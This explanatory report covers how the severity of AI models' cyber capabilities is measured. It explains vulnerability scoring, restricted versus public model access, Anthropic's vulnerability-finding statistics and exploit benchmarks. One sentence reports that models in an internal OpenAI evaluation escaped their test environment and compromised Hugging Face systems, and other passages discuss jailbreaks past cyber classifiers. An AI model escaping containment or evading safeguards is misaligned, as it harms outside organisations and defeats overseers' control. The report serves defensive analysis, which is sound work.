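# Measuring the severity of AI cyber capabilities and comparing restricted models with public ones

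## What is being measured, and which models are restricted

AI models that read and write computer code can also find security flaws in it, and the strongest can turn those flaws into working attacks. Software companies can use this ability to fix their products before anyone breaks into them, but criminals can use it to break in. In 2026, several developers therefore offered some of their models only to users they had checked. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, did this with Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April, and OpenAI and Google run similar schemes. Judging whether such a restriction makes sense requires some computer security terms and a careful use of the word "severity".

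### Flaws, attacks and fixes

Suppose a small firm maintains a booking program that a few hundred clinics use. Patients should see only their own appointments, but a mistake in the code lets anyone who has logged in open other patients' records. The mistake is a *vulnerability*, a flaw in software or its configuration that lets someone do what the system should forbid. A clinic that never changed the program's default administrator password also has a vulnerability, even if the code has no mistakes. An *exploit* is code, or a sequence of actions, that makes use of a vulnerability. In this example, it might be a script that copies the records of every patient at every clinic. Writing an exploit is a separate task from finding the flaw and is often harder, and no one ever finds a way to exploit some flaws.

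The mistake is a *zero-day* as long as the firm doesn't know about it and so has no fix. Once a researcher reports it, the firm writes a *patch*, a change to the program that removes the mistake. The flaw also receives a *CVE* number, its identifier in a public catalogue called Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures. Clinics that put off installing the patch stay exposed, perhaps more than before, because anyone can now study the patch and work out what it repaired. Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*, call a flaw that is known but not yet widely patched an *N-day*.

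The researcher's next report describes a flaw in the password-reset page. The firm spends an afternoon investigating and finds that another part of the program already blocks the attack, so the report is a *false positive*. An AI model can produce thousands of reports, so the total means little until someone has checked how many describe real flaws.

SecurityBrief UK reported that OpenAI used one of its models to find a recent flaw in Google's Chrome browser, that Google fixed it and gave it the identifier CVE-2026-15903, and that OpenAI described it as high-severity. The identifier does not indicate severity, because minor flaws get CVE numbers too.

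### Four things called severity

"High-severity" there describes a flaw. People use the same word of three other things, and it is easy to slide from one to another.

- The severity of a *flaw* is how much damage someone could do by exploiting it. A mistake that exposes every patient's record is worse than one that crashes the booking page for a minute.
- The severity of a *model's capability* is how much of an attacker's work the model can do, how reliably, and with how little human help.
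- The severity of a *safeguard failure* is how much of that capability a user gains by getting past the refusals and filters around the model. A trick that makes a model explain something any textbook explains has released almost nothing.
- The severity of *harm* is what happens to people and organisations in the end: stolen records, lost money, a hospital that has to turn patients away.

One of Mythos Preview's best-known discoveries shows how far these can diverge. The model found a 16-year-old vulnerability in FFmpeg, a library that many programs use to play and convert video. Automated testing tools had run the vulnerable line of code five million times without catching the problem, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026). FFmpeg is about as thoroughly tested as any software in the world, so the discovery is good evidence of what the model can do. However, Carlini and colleagues,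 who work at Anthropic, did not consider the flaw critical and thought it would be hard to turn into a working exploit. Anthropic's own staff ran the search, so nobody had to get past any safeguards, and the maintainers have since patched the flaw, which leaves little room for harm.

The label "critical" can also cause confusion, because it is a common grade for the worst flaws and OpenAI also uses it for models in its Preparedness Framework, the company's own scale of dangerous capabilities. GPT-6 Astra was OpenAI's first model to reach that level for cybersecurity. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), this means that Astra, given suitable tools and access, can discover flaws nobody knew about in a wide range of well-defended systems and devise new exploits for them, with no need for step-by-step human direction. OpenAI still released the model broadly, with stronger safeguards.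 The grade describes what Astra can do, not how much of that ability an ordinary customer can use.

The step from capability to harm is the longest. "An impressive skill is not automatically a dangerous capability," writes Carter Musheno in *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, a paper from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a research institute in Washington. Musheno pictures a harmful outcome as a gate and an actor's resources as a ladder. A state or a criminal group already has many rungs (expertise, money, tools, access to the target), while a novice has few, and a model matters to the extent that it supplies rungs the actor lacked. In the case of the clinics, a model that could find the mistake and write the script would help a resentful patient with no training a great deal, but it would add much less for a gang that already employs people who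 can do both. This difference is usually called *uplift*, or capability gain, and it always depends on the baseline of tools, people or models that the attacker had anyway.

### Forms of access

The most restrictive way to release a model is to offer it only to vetted users. Mythos Preview went to the members of Project Glasswing, a programme that Anthropic launched alongside the model so that defenders could find and fix vulnerabilities in software that much else depends on. Eleven organisations joined Anthropic at the launch, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and more than 40 others that build or maintain critical software also received access. Anthropic committed up to $100 million in usage credits. On 2 June it announced about 150 more members in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026).

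Vetting has since become a standing procedure. Under Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, which took its present form on 6 October, applicants seek one of three tiers:

- Defense Access covers work such as analysing malware and checking reported vulnerabilities. Individuals can apply with a government identity document and a description of their work, and Anthropic aims to answer within two days.
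- Red Team Access covers authorised break-in tests and the development of exploits. Only organisations can apply, for up to 75 users each. They must attest to background checks and other security controls, and supply evidence of their expertise or standing.
- Specialized Access, for up to 25 users, is for testing systems such as power grids and interbank transfers. Anthropic reviews these applications with the US government, and existing Glasswing members move to this tier.

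Some activities, including extortion and denial-of-service attacks, remain forbidden in every tier. Every tier includes Mythos models, but the safeguards vary. In April, only roughly fifty organisations had access to restricted models. Access can now extend to an independent researcher with a passport and an approved application, so claims about a restricted model should include the date as well as the model's name.

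OpenAI's equivalent, Daybreak, has a Blue tier for defensive work and a Red tier for authorised attack simulation and vulnerability research. Shao (2026) reported in *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model* that Google's Fairwind Program lets vetted defenders use the company's Gemini 4 Argon model without cyber guardrails.

Most leading models are public but hosted, meaning that customers send requests to computers the developer controls and never get a copy of the model. The developer can train the model to refuse, screen requests with classifiers (separate AI systems that look for misuse), monitor traffic, ban accounts and, if necessary, withdraw the model. According to OpenAI's current access rules, customers with ordinary accounts get GPT-6 Astra with standard safeguards, while organisations that have Daybreak Red switched on get fewer refusals from the same model. A test score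 for "GPT-6 Astra" is therefore hard to interpret unless the tester reports which safeguards were on.

A developer gives up this control when it releases an open-weight model, because anyone can download, run and change the weights, which are the numbers, fixed in training, that determine how the model behaves. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, describes the benefits and risks. Users can keep their data on their own machines, adapt the model to their needs and rely on a version that no provider can alter. They can also remove the safeguards and run copies where nobody can monitor them. The developer cannot recall the model if it later proves more dangerous than expected.

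### One model under two names

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released one underlying model as two products, Claude Fable 5 for general use and Claude Mythos 5 for Glasswing members. The products differ in their safeguards. When Fable 5's classifiers detect a request about cybersecurity, the less capable Claude Opus 4.8 answers instead, and the user receives a notice. Anthropic lifted the cyber safeguards for Mythos 5.

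Anthropic reported at the launch that more than 95 percent of Fable 5 sessions involved no such switch, and that in those sessions Fable 5 performed essentially as well as Mythos 5. The classifiers were deliberately broad and also caught some harmless requests. When Anthropic ran its cyber evaluations with the classifiers set to block outright, and with nobody trying to evade them, Fable 5 made no progress on the tasks. Fable 5 therefore has very high cyber capability, but users can access little of it as long as the safeguards hold. Anyone who gets past the classifiers is essentially using Mythos 5, the restricted model, which is why the severity of a jailbreak (a way of prompting a model that gets past its safeguards) matters so much for models of this kind.

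Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* confirms that Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, the company's current pair, again share one underlying model. OpenAI, by contrast, trains its Cyber models both to be better at security work and to refuse less of it, Shao reported. A gap in cyber scores between Fable 5 and Mythos 5 therefore measures the effect of the safeguards, while a gap between GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6 Cyber may reflect differences in skill, refusal rates or both.

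### The models that recur

Nine models come up repeatedly in the published comparisons. OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026), posted on 7 May, puts the release of GPT-5.5 two weeks earlier. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) describes the staged release of GPT-6 Astra, and Rojas's *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models* (2026) gives the terms for GPT-6.2 Astra. Sebastian Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) gives the date the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro became public.

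| Model | Developer | Released | Who can use it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | Anthropic | 7 April 2026 | Project Glasswing members only |
| GPT-5.5 | OpenAI | Late April 2026 | The public, with safeguards; approved Daybreak users get fewer refusals |
| GLM-5.2 | Z.ai | June 2026 | Anyone; open weights |
| Claude Fable 5 | Anthropic | 9 June 2026 | The public, with safeguards, apart from a suspension that began that month |
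| Claude Mythos 5 | Anthropic | 9 June 2026 | Vetted users, at first Glasswing members |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | 3 September 2026 | Daybreak organisations first, then paying ChatGPT customers and developers, with safeguards |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Moonshot | 23 October 2026; weights on 4 November | Anyone; open weights |
| GPT-6 Cyber | OpenAI | 5 November 2026 | Daybreak Red organisations with a separate approval for this model |
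| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 17 November 2026 | Paying ChatGPT customers, Edu users and developers, with safeguards; fewer refusals only under Daybreak Red |

### Why the comparison matters

Restricting a model protects people only if those without access cannot get the same help elsewhere. If a public model does the job as well, attackers will use that one, and the restriction mostly burdens defenders who have not passed the vetting. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) reported that organisations spent two months lobbying Anthropic for access to Mythos Preview, and the company acknowledged that Fable 5's filters might divert some legitimate security work. *Behold Mythos!*, a news analysis from the education company DeepLearning.AI, mentions observers who suspect that the restriction is partly an effort to persuade the market that Anthropic has the most powerful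 technology, although the article itself finds the split between a restricted and a guarded version reasonable. A company's motives are hard to test from outside, but it is easier to check whether its restricted model does things that public models cannot.

Restricting which customers may use a model does not prevent harm that the model causes during its developer's own testing, and comparing products will not reveal this limit. On 21 July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that models in an internal cybersecurity evaluation had escaped their test environment and compromised systems at Hugging Face, another AI company. CSIS discusses the incident at length.

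Anthropic did not present its restriction as permanent. Carlini and colleagues described the aim as letting defenders secure the most important systems before models with similar capabilities become broadly available. AISI likewise treats the gap between closed and open-weight models as time to prepare, and put it at four to seven months in its mid-2026 tests. How much a hospital or bank can do in that time depends partly on whether it has access to the stronger model. In August, OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) already warned that defenders had less and less time to prepare.

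Governments need the same comparison to decide when to step in. The US government already helps review Specialized Access applications, and for a time it placed Mythos 5 under export controls. Musheno advises official evaluators to test what novices, experts, organisations and states can each accomplish with and without a model. This is much harder than counting the vulnerabilities a model has found, but a government deciding whether to keep a model off the market needs to know whether an attacker gains anything from it, which the count cannot show.

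## Deciding whether a discovered vulnerability is significant

A count of vulnerabilities gives equal weight to a flaw that crashes a rarely used tool and one that exposes every patient's record. Judging a flaw's significance means establishing whether it is real and new, how severe it is, whether attackers could exploit it in practice, how widely people use the software, and whether existing tools or models could have found it. Public scoring systems help with severity and the likelihood of attack. Answering the other questions mostly takes people who know the software, and they are scarce.

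### Real and new

Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines a "candidate" as any distinct crash or suspected vulnerability that a Claude model produces, before anyone has checked it. A reviewer then tries to reproduce the problem, but even a reproducible problem may be an ordinary bug with no bearing on security. Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, lists several things that maintainers are best placed to judge, such as whether an attacker can reach the faulty code and whether the problem lies outside what the project undertakes to protect. In the clinics' booking program, for example, a mistake that only the firm's own administrator can trigger may be a real bug but give nobody any power they didn't already have.

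A real flaw may also be known already. Garrity, who tracks Project Glasswing for the security company VulnCheck, found 18 flaws that maintainers had patched before Anthropic reported them. Delays in reporting make this more likely, because other researchers are searching the same code with similar tools.

Anthropic's published "true positive" rate is the share of the model's findings that were real bugs, including duplicates and "won't fix" findings (bugs the maintainer is unlikely to address). The share that were both new and worth fixing must be lower.

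### Scoring severity

The usual scale for severity is the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS). FIRST, a non-profit organisation that supports security incident teams, maintains it. The current version, 4.0, has four groups of metrics, which FIRST's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System* (2023) sets out in detail:

- Base metrics describe the flaw itself. Five of them cover how hard it is to exploit, for instance whether the attacker needs an account. Six cover the damage to confidentiality, integrity and availability, both on the vulnerable system and on other systems.
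- The Threat group has a single metric, exploit maturity, which records whether anyone has published exploit code or attacked the flaw.
- Environmental metrics let an organisation adjust the score to its own defences and to the importance of the affected system.
- Supplemental metrics add context and never change the score.

The result is a number from 0 to 10. *Vulnerability Metrics*, a page from the US government's National Vulnerability Database, classifies 0.1 to 3.9 as low, 4.0 to 6.9 as medium, 7.0 to 8.9 as high, and 9.0 or more as critical.

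One example is Log4Shell, a flaw in Log4j, a free logging component used in much Java software. The flaw became public in December 2021, and a patch has long been available. *v3.1 vs v4.0*, a practitioner's guide, gives Log4Shell's CVSS 4.0 vector, the string of abbreviations that records each judgement behind a score.

An attacker can exploit the vulnerability over a network (AV:N), has no built-in defences to get around (AC:L), and needs no special conditions (AT:N), no account (PR:N) and no action by another user (UI:N). A successful attack causes a total loss of confidentiality, integrity and availability, both on the vulnerable system (VC, VI and VA, all high) and on systems beyond it (SC, SI and SA, also high). Every value is the worst available, so the score is 10.0. The mistake in the booking program would score lower, because the attacker needs a patient's login and can read records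 but not change them or shut anything down.

A company that runs Log4j only on a network cut off from the internet could lower the first value from "network" to "adjacent" when calculating its own score. Few published scores include such adjustments. NVD supplies only the Base metrics, and if nobody has entered threat information, the score is calculated as if attackers were already exploiting the flaw. When a vendor announces a vulnerability without details, NVD scores it 10.0, so a published 10.0 may reflect a lack of public information rather than a catastrophic flaw.

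NVD warns that "CVSS is not a measure of risk." The score leaves out how likely an attack is, unless someone has filled in the threat metric, and FIRST says that the number of affected customers and the money lost in a breach are outside the scope of CVSS. FIRST also tells analysts to assume that the attacker knows everything about the flaw, and to disregard how it was found. The 16-year-old mistake in FFmpeg would get the same score if a student had found it in an afternoon. A CVSS score is therefore poor evidence of a model's skill, even if it is useful for deciding what to patch.

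### Will anyone exploit it?

The best evidence that a flaw is exploitable is a working exploit, and how often models can produce one is a separate measurement. To estimate whether criminals will try to exploit a flaw, FIRST and academic researchers developed the Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS). It uses machine learning to give each catalogued flaw a probability, updated daily, that an exploitation attempt will be observed in the next 30 days. CMS, the US agency that runs Medicare, points out that this covers any attempt, so failed attacks count too.

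*Enhancing Vulnerability Prioritization* (2023) compares the third version of EPSS, trained on 6.4 million observed exploit attempts, with other ways of choosing which vulnerabilities to fix, including CVSS scores. EPSS did better on both coverage, the share of exploited vulnerabilities that a method selects, and efficiency, the share of selected vulnerabilities that attackers exploit. EPSS's developers ran this test themselves, but the result is plausible because CVSS base scores were never meant to predict attacks.

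A low monthly figure can conceal a considerable risk over a year. *When Cyber Scoring Systems Diverge* (2026) gives the conversion:

$$P_{365} = 1 - (1 - P_{30})^{365/30}$$

A flaw with a 5 percent chance of being attacked in the next month has about a 46 percent chance of being attacked within a year, if the monthly risk stays constant. It rarely does, because the EPSS score changes as soon as someone publishes exploit code. According to *Conflicting Scores, Confusing Signals* (2025), EPSS also does not account for the damage an attack would do or a particular organisation's defences. The same study notes that FIRST does not release the underlying data or the model, so outsiders cannot recalculate a score.

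The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) keeps a simpler record, the Known Exploited Vulnerabilities catalogue. CISA adds a flaw, such as Log4Shell, once there is reliable evidence that attackers have used it. It does not grade the entries, and the catalogue omits flaws whose exploitation nobody has noticed yet.

Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization (SSVC) produces a decision instead of a score. In CISA's version, an analyst considers whether attackers already exploit the flaw, whether they could automate the attack, how much control it would give them, and how much the affected system matters to the organisation's work and to public well-being. The answers lead to one of four decisions, ranging from tracking the flaw to acting on it as soon as possible. A hospital and a games company can properly reach different decisions about the same flaw, so SSVC is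 useful to each of them but unsuitable for comparing the discoveries of two AI models.

EPSS and the CISA catalogue help little with a flaw that a model has just found, because the flaw has no CVE number, nobody has discussed it online, and no attacker is known to have used it. At that stage, a reviewer has the Base metrics, any exploit the finder has built, and an idea of how many people run the software.

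How widely the affected software is used can outweigh the other factors. Anthropic reported that Mythos Preview found a flaw in wolfSSL, a cryptography library on billions of devices, and built an exploit that could forge the certificates a browser uses to recognise a bank's website. The flaw, CVE-2026-5194, was real, new and severe, and has since been patched. Few of the model's other findings have as much public evidence.

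### From 23,019 candidates to 97 fixes

Anthropic published its first detailed count on 22 May 2026, after using Mythos Preview to scan more than 1,000 open-source projects. The model had produced 23,019 candidate vulnerabilities. The dashboard text quoted by Coopersmith (2026), in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*, shows that the maintainers of 281 projects had received reports. Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked* mistakenly attributes all the candidates to those 281 projects. The later column below comes from Anthropic's (2026) update of 2 November and covers other Claude models as well as Mythos Preview.

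| Stage | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 1,900 | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as valid | 1,726 (90.8%) | 6,009 (94.2%) |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 in 281 projects | 5,087 in 680 projects |
| Acknowledged by maintainers | 1,451 | 3,635 |
| Fixed upstream (in the project's own code) | 97 | 629 |
| Advisories | 88 fixed flaws with an advisory or CVE number | 733 identifiers, sometimes two for one flaw |

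Not every group in the table is a subset of the one above it, though the layout suggests a funnel. Of the 1,596 reports in May, 1,129 had skipped the review because maintainers had asked to receive findings unchecked. Garrity (2026), in *Observations on Anthropic's Vulnerability Disclosure Ledger*, calculated that only 467 were validated. Anthropic had therefore passed on about a quarter of the 1,726 confirmed flaws. "Acknowledged" means only that the maintainer replied.

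By May, outside firms had reviewed about 1,900 of the candidates, or 8 percent. This sample does not support applying its 90.8 percent rate of real flaws to all the candidates, which would put Mythos Preview's total at some 20,900. Echo, the supply-chain security company that compiled the figures for Help Net Security, cautioned that the reviewed candidates were unlikely to be a random draw, and Anthropic's own figures support this. About nine in ten came from the group that the model itself had rated high or critical, which made up only 27 percent of the total. Reviewers had looked at very few of the 16,817 candidates with lower ratings. Without an assumption about the unreviewed candidates, the share of real flaws could be anywhere from 7.5 percent to 99 percent. It is presumably far above 7.5 percent, but a random sample of a few hundred would show this much better than 1,900 selected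 cases.

Anthropic made a narrower projection. Reviewers had checked 1,752 of the 6,202 candidates rated high or critical, and had confirmed that level of severity for 62.4 percent of those they checked. If the same share holds for the whole group, it contains nearly 3,900 serious flaws. This projection is easier to defend because reviewers had checked 28 percent of the group, but it still assumes that they did not start with the most convincing reports.

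By November the reviewed share had doubled to about 17 percent, and the confirmation rate had risen slightly. Duplicates also make the number of reports an unreliable measure. Three of the November totals, including the number of findings reported to maintainers, were lower than in October because Anthropic had discovered that many of its reported findings duplicated one another and had stopped counting the duplicates.

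Garrity has also questioned the high true-positive rate, because in late August Anthropic's ledger of individual findings held more withdrawn or duplicate entries (247) than fixed ones (202). But Anthropic also withdraws an entry when someone edits its details and creates a new one, so the withdrawals are not a count of mistakes. Garrity also observed that the dashboard reported 421 patched findings when the ledger showed 202, which is harder to explain away.

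Patches are better evidence than confirmations, because a maintainer who writes one has accepted that something needed fixing, but they come late. Anthropic gave three reasons why there were only 97 fixes in May: most reports were still within the customary 90 days before publication, some maintainers fix flaws without announcing it, and many had more reports than they could handle. Some had asked the company to slow down. The number of fixes is therefore well below the number of useful discoveries.

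### How well the model's severity ratings hold up

Claims of "thousands of high- and critical-severity vulnerabilities" usually rest on the model's own ratings, and how often other people agree with those ratings depends greatly on who checks them. In November, Anthropic compared Claude's ratings of 1,868 findings with the outside firms' ratings and found that they matched exactly in 88.0 percent of cases. Agreement was much weaker for the 302 findings that Claude had rated critical. The firms upheld 170 of those ratings, or 56 percent, and lowered most of the others to high.

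In the same comparison, about 96 percent of the findings that Claude had rated high or critical stayed at one of those two levels, compared with 62.4 percent in May. Part of the difference arises because the May figure counts false positives as failures. Without them, it rises to 69 percent. Selection probably explains much of the rest. The November comparison covers only findings in the disclosure ledger, which lists what Anthropic has reported or plans to report, and the company reports critical and high-severity flaws first. Findings that a firm had downgraded to low were therefore less likely to be included. The model may also have become better at rating severity, but these numbers are not enough to establish that.

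Maintainers have rated vulnerabilities as less severe than Claude has. Garrity found that, among the findings that had ratings from both in late August, Claude had rated 91.5 percent high or critical and the maintainers 51.3 percent. In an earlier batch of 27 flaws with CVE numbers, described by Help Net Security, the model had rated eight critical, and only one kept that rating after maintainers and independent scorers assessed them. The model tended to miss conditions that limit an attack. For a flaw in Temporal Server, a program for running automated workflows, it described an attacker who could control other users' workflows. The maintainers scored the flaw 2.3, which is low, because the attacker would already need a privileged internal credential and could affect only workflows they knew about.

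CVSS scores depend on conditions that source code seldom reveals, such as who holds which credentials and how people install a program. Anthropic gives a similar explanation, that maintainers apply project-specific rules Claude does not see. Outsiders cannot check how much of the gap this explains. FIRST requires anyone who publishes CVSS scores to publish the vector too, but the ledger lists severity only in words such as "high" and "critical". Garrity complained that nobody can tell which judgement went wrong.

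The Glasswing partners' ratings are even harder to assess. Anthropic said in May that about 50 partners had together found more than ten thousand high- or critical-severity flaws in their own software. These are separate from the open-source findings, and there is no comparable table of reviews, patches and downgrades for them.

### One flaw in cURL, 271 in Firefox

Individual organisations that tried Mythos Preview had very different impressions of it. The maintainers of cURL, a widely used tool and library for transferring data, received five findings and confirmed one low-severity vulnerability. Lead maintainer Daniel Stenberg saw no evidence that the model found more, or more advanced, problems than earlier tools had. The other reports in the table come from Anthropic's May update and Epoch AI's review of the public evidence, *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026).

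| Organisation | What it reported |
|---|---|
| cURL | One low-severity vulnerability, one ordinary bug and three false positives |
| Mozilla | 271 vulnerabilities found and fixed in version 150 of the Firefox browser; no entirely new classes of flaw |
| Palo Alto Networks | A year's worth of penetration testing in under three weeks, using models from several developers |
| Cloudflare | 2,000 bugs in its most important systems, 400 of them high or critical, with fewer false positives than human testers produce |
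| Amazon Web Services (AWS) | More places to strengthen code in some of its best-tested environments; better than earlier models |

These organisations measured different things. Mozilla counted vulnerabilities, Cloudflare counted bugs, and Palo Alto Networks measured the labour it had saved, but its figure can't be divided between Mythos Preview and OpenAI's models. AWS gave no number in the account that Epoch AI cites.

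The maturity of the code explains part of the contrast. Few programs have been audited as often as cURL, and its maintainers had already run several AI scanners over it, so the easier flaws were gone. It is also much smaller than a browser and does fewer things. Firefox is mature too, but it had received less attention from AI. *Partnering with Mozilla to improve Firefox's security* (Ben Asher, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reported that Claude Opus 4.6 had found 22 vulnerabilities in Firefox in two weeks earlier in the year, 14 of which Mozilla rated high-severity. Since an older model found that many so quickly, there were probably many more.

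Epoch AI goes further, suggesting that earlier tools had found everything in cURL that Mythos Preview would otherwise have discovered. This may be right, but cURL could still have contained other vulnerabilities. AISLE, which sells its own AI scanner, says its tool found six more after the cURL maintainers had fixed the one Mythos Preview found, and that all six received CVE numbers. If so, Mythos Preview's poor result also reflects what it missed in that search.

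A flaw's significance also depends on whether it can be chained with others. Cloudflare and Palo Alto Networks both observed that Mythos Preview could combine several low-severity bugs into one high-severity exploit. Suppose one flaw in the booking program reveals the internal number of each patient's file, and another lets a user open any file whose number they know. A reviewer who scores each flaw separately may call both minor, although together they expose every record. Large systems with many connected parts offer more opportunities for chaining than a single library does, and a team that sees such a chain has reason to fix bugs it would once have postponed. The cURL maintainers had one minor flaw and nothing to combine it with. Chaining does less to explain Mozilla's figure of 271, which counts separate vulnerabilities.

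A third explanation is that defenders had more money to search for vulnerabilities. Epoch AI found that newly recorded high and critical vulnerabilities for 21 notable organisations exceeded the 2025 baseline by 142 percent in April and 262 percent in May. But Glasswing's usage credits had just given many defenders a large search budget, and an older model with the same budget might have found many of the same flaws. Epoch AI concluded that Mythos Preview's advantage in discovery probably came more from fewer false positives and better judgement of severity. Maintainers often lower its severity ratings, but earlier models may have judged severity even less accurately.

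### Flaws that other models would miss

Whether another model could have found the same flaw matters to a developer deciding what to let the public do with a powerful model, though not to a clinic that needs the patch. When Anthropic made Fable 5 available again after the suspension, it listed "high-uplift vulnerability finding" among the activities the model's safeguards aim to block, and defined it as finding "vulnerabilities that are not easily found by other widely available models". Finding flaws that other models or tools can already identify falls into a lower-risk category.

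Refusing to help with a single flaw is useful only if attackers cannot get the same help elsewhere, and the same argument applies to restricting a whole model. Anthropic adds that defenders generally gain more than attackers when people find and report flaws, so it wants Fable 5 to help with flaws that many public models can find anyway.

One objection is that this makes significance depend on which other tools have been tested. In Anthropic's own example, from its draft scale for jailbreaks, one jailbroken model finds Log4Shell in December 2021, when no other tool could, and another finds it today, when every scanner detects it. The capability gain is serious in the first case and zero in the second, although both models did the same thing. Log4Shell scores 10.0 in CVSS on either date, and a company that never installed the patch is no safer now that the flaw is well known.

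A relative measure is still the right one for deciding what to withhold, but it is misleading to treat it as a fact about the flaw alone. Whether a flaw is "high-uplift" also depends on which competing models exist at the time, so the release of one new model can change the answer.

The label is also hard to apply to a new discovery. If nobody has run another model on the same code, the lack of an earlier report is weak evidence that other models would have missed the flaw. The order in which tools search the code can also affect which one gets credit. The flaws that earlier scanners found in cURL were no longer there when Mythos Preview searched it. If it had searched first, it might have been credited with those flaws without being any more capable. Researchers have tried to settle such questions by giving smaller models the code in which Mythos Preview found flaws, but the results depend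 heavily on how much help the smaller models get.

Anthropic partly avoids the problem with a second criterion based on what people can do instead of what models can do, a standard that changes more slowly. Under this criterion, it also aims to block the discovery of very complex vulnerabilities that typically only top experts can identify. However, the definition of high-uplift finding does not specify which models to use for comparison, or how many attempts or how much computing they should get before a flaw counts as one they cannot easily find.

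## Grading what a model can exploit, from one flaw to a whole network

An attacker can't use a flaw until someone writes an exploit for it, and one exploit is rarely enough. A criminal who breaks into the clinics' booking program still has to get from that server to a hospital's other machines before shutting anything down. Published tests cover these stages at different scales. The smallest involve one flaw in one program, others use real phones and databases, and the largest simulate an attack on a whole company.

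### From a crash to a takeover

Many of the most serious flaws are memory errors, in which a program reads or writes memory it shouldn't. The first sign is usually a crash. An attacker who can only cause crashes can interrupt a service, but one who can control the error may be able to make the program run instructions of their choice. Most crashes never lead to that kind of control, so a test that counts every crash as a successful attack overstates how dangerous a model is.

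Anthropic grades crashes on a five-tier scale, from a basic crash (tier 1) to full control of what the program does next (tier 5). Carlini and colleagues used the scale to test models on about a thousand open-source repositories from OSS-Fuzz, a Google service that continuously feeds malformed input to free software to find bugs. Each model got one run at each of roughly 7,000 entry points into the code, and Anthropic graded the worst crash the model produced.

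Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 reached tier 1 in 150 to 175 cases and tier 2 in about 100, but each reached tier 3 only once. Mythos Preview produced 595 crashes in the bottom two tiers and a handful in the next two. It also took complete control of ten fully patched programs. A plain count of crashes would have made Mythos Preview look roughly twice as capable as the older models and hidden the ten takeovers, which neither older model achieved.

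Ten takeovers from 7,000 runs is a low yield. It would discourage an attacker who had to break into one particular program, but it would be plenty for one who could use any of a thousand. Further runs at the same entry points might also have produced more takeovers.

On the ladder, a model has to find a flaw before it can exploit it. Anthropic's Firefox 147 test measures only the second skill. Opus 4.6 had found flaws in that version's JavaScript engine, the part of the browser that runs code from websites, and Mozilla fixed them all in version 148. When Anthropic had Opus 4.6 try to exploit them, it succeeded twice in several hundred attempts. Mythos Preview succeeded 181 times in the same test, and in 29 further attempts it gained control of the processor's registers, a partial success.

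Many of the 181 successful attempts must have used the same flaws, so they are not 181 different ways into Firefox. The exploits also ran in the engine's own shell, a stand-alone program without the barriers that a complete browser puts around the engine. The difference between the models is still striking, because both worked on the same flaws. Opus 4.6 found these flaws but almost never managed to exploit them, so a model's record of finding vulnerabilities is a poor guide to whether it can exploit them.

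### When the tester supplies the flaw

Two public benchmarks from May 2026 also start from known flaws. *ExploitBench* (Lee and Brumley, 2026) uses flaws in V8, the JavaScript engine of Chrome and Edge. *ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) covers V8, the Linux kernel (the core of the operating system) and a wide range of ordinary programs.

| | ExploitBench | ExploitGym |
|---|---|---|
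| Flaws | 41 in V8 | 520 in ordinary programs, 185 in V8, 193 in the Linux kernel |
| What the model gets | A description and the patch | A description and an input that triggers the flaw, but no patch |
| Limit | 300 turns per run, best of three runs | Two hours, one run |
| Standard defences | On | Off in the main results, on in a repeat |
| Grade | How far the model got, in 16 steps | Success or failure |

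ExploitBench groups its 16 steps into five tiers, numbered in the opposite direction from Anthropic's. At tier 5, the lowest, a model reaches the faulty code. It then triggers the flaw, gains limited control inside V8's sandbox (a barrier meant to contain damage), gains control of memory outside the sandbox, and, at tier 1, runs its own code. The grader checks the higher steps automatically, using values that change on every run, so a model cannot pass by claiming success.

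Grading the intermediate steps shows differences between models that a pass/fail score would miss. Claude Opus 4.7 and the smaller Haiku 4.5 both failed to run their own code, but Opus 4.7 triggered 24 of the 41 flaws and gained some control inside the sandbox on 12, while Haiku 4.5 triggered five and went no further. Mythos Preview reached the top step on 18 flaws. No public model reached that step in the main set-up. Google offers $10,000 to the first person who submits a working exploit for any of these flaws, and Mythos Preview's runs cost $204 each on average.

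Lee and Brumley also tried prompting models during a run, for example to keep going when they stopped early. With these prompts, GPT-5.5 gained some control inside the sandbox on 22 flaws instead of 13, but Gemini 3.1 Pro fell from 16 to 8. A benchmark score therefore depends partly on the scaffold, meaning the tools and instructions through which the model works.

In ExploitGym, a model succeeds if it exploits its assigned flaw to retrieve a secret value that only unauthorised code can reach. Mythos Preview did this for 157 of the 898 flaws, more than any other model. When Wang and colleagues repeated the successful attacks with standard defences switched on, 45 still worked. This is still a serious result because the model needed no human help.

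The second condition excludes 69 of the 226 attacks in which Mythos Preview retrieved the secret value, because they used a flaw other than the one it had received. Usually it had found a more useful flaw nearby. In a few cases, models rejected the supplied flaw as useless and searched for another. The remaining 157 attacks are the right count for judging whether a model can exploit a particular flaw, but the full 226 are better for judging whether it can break into the program.

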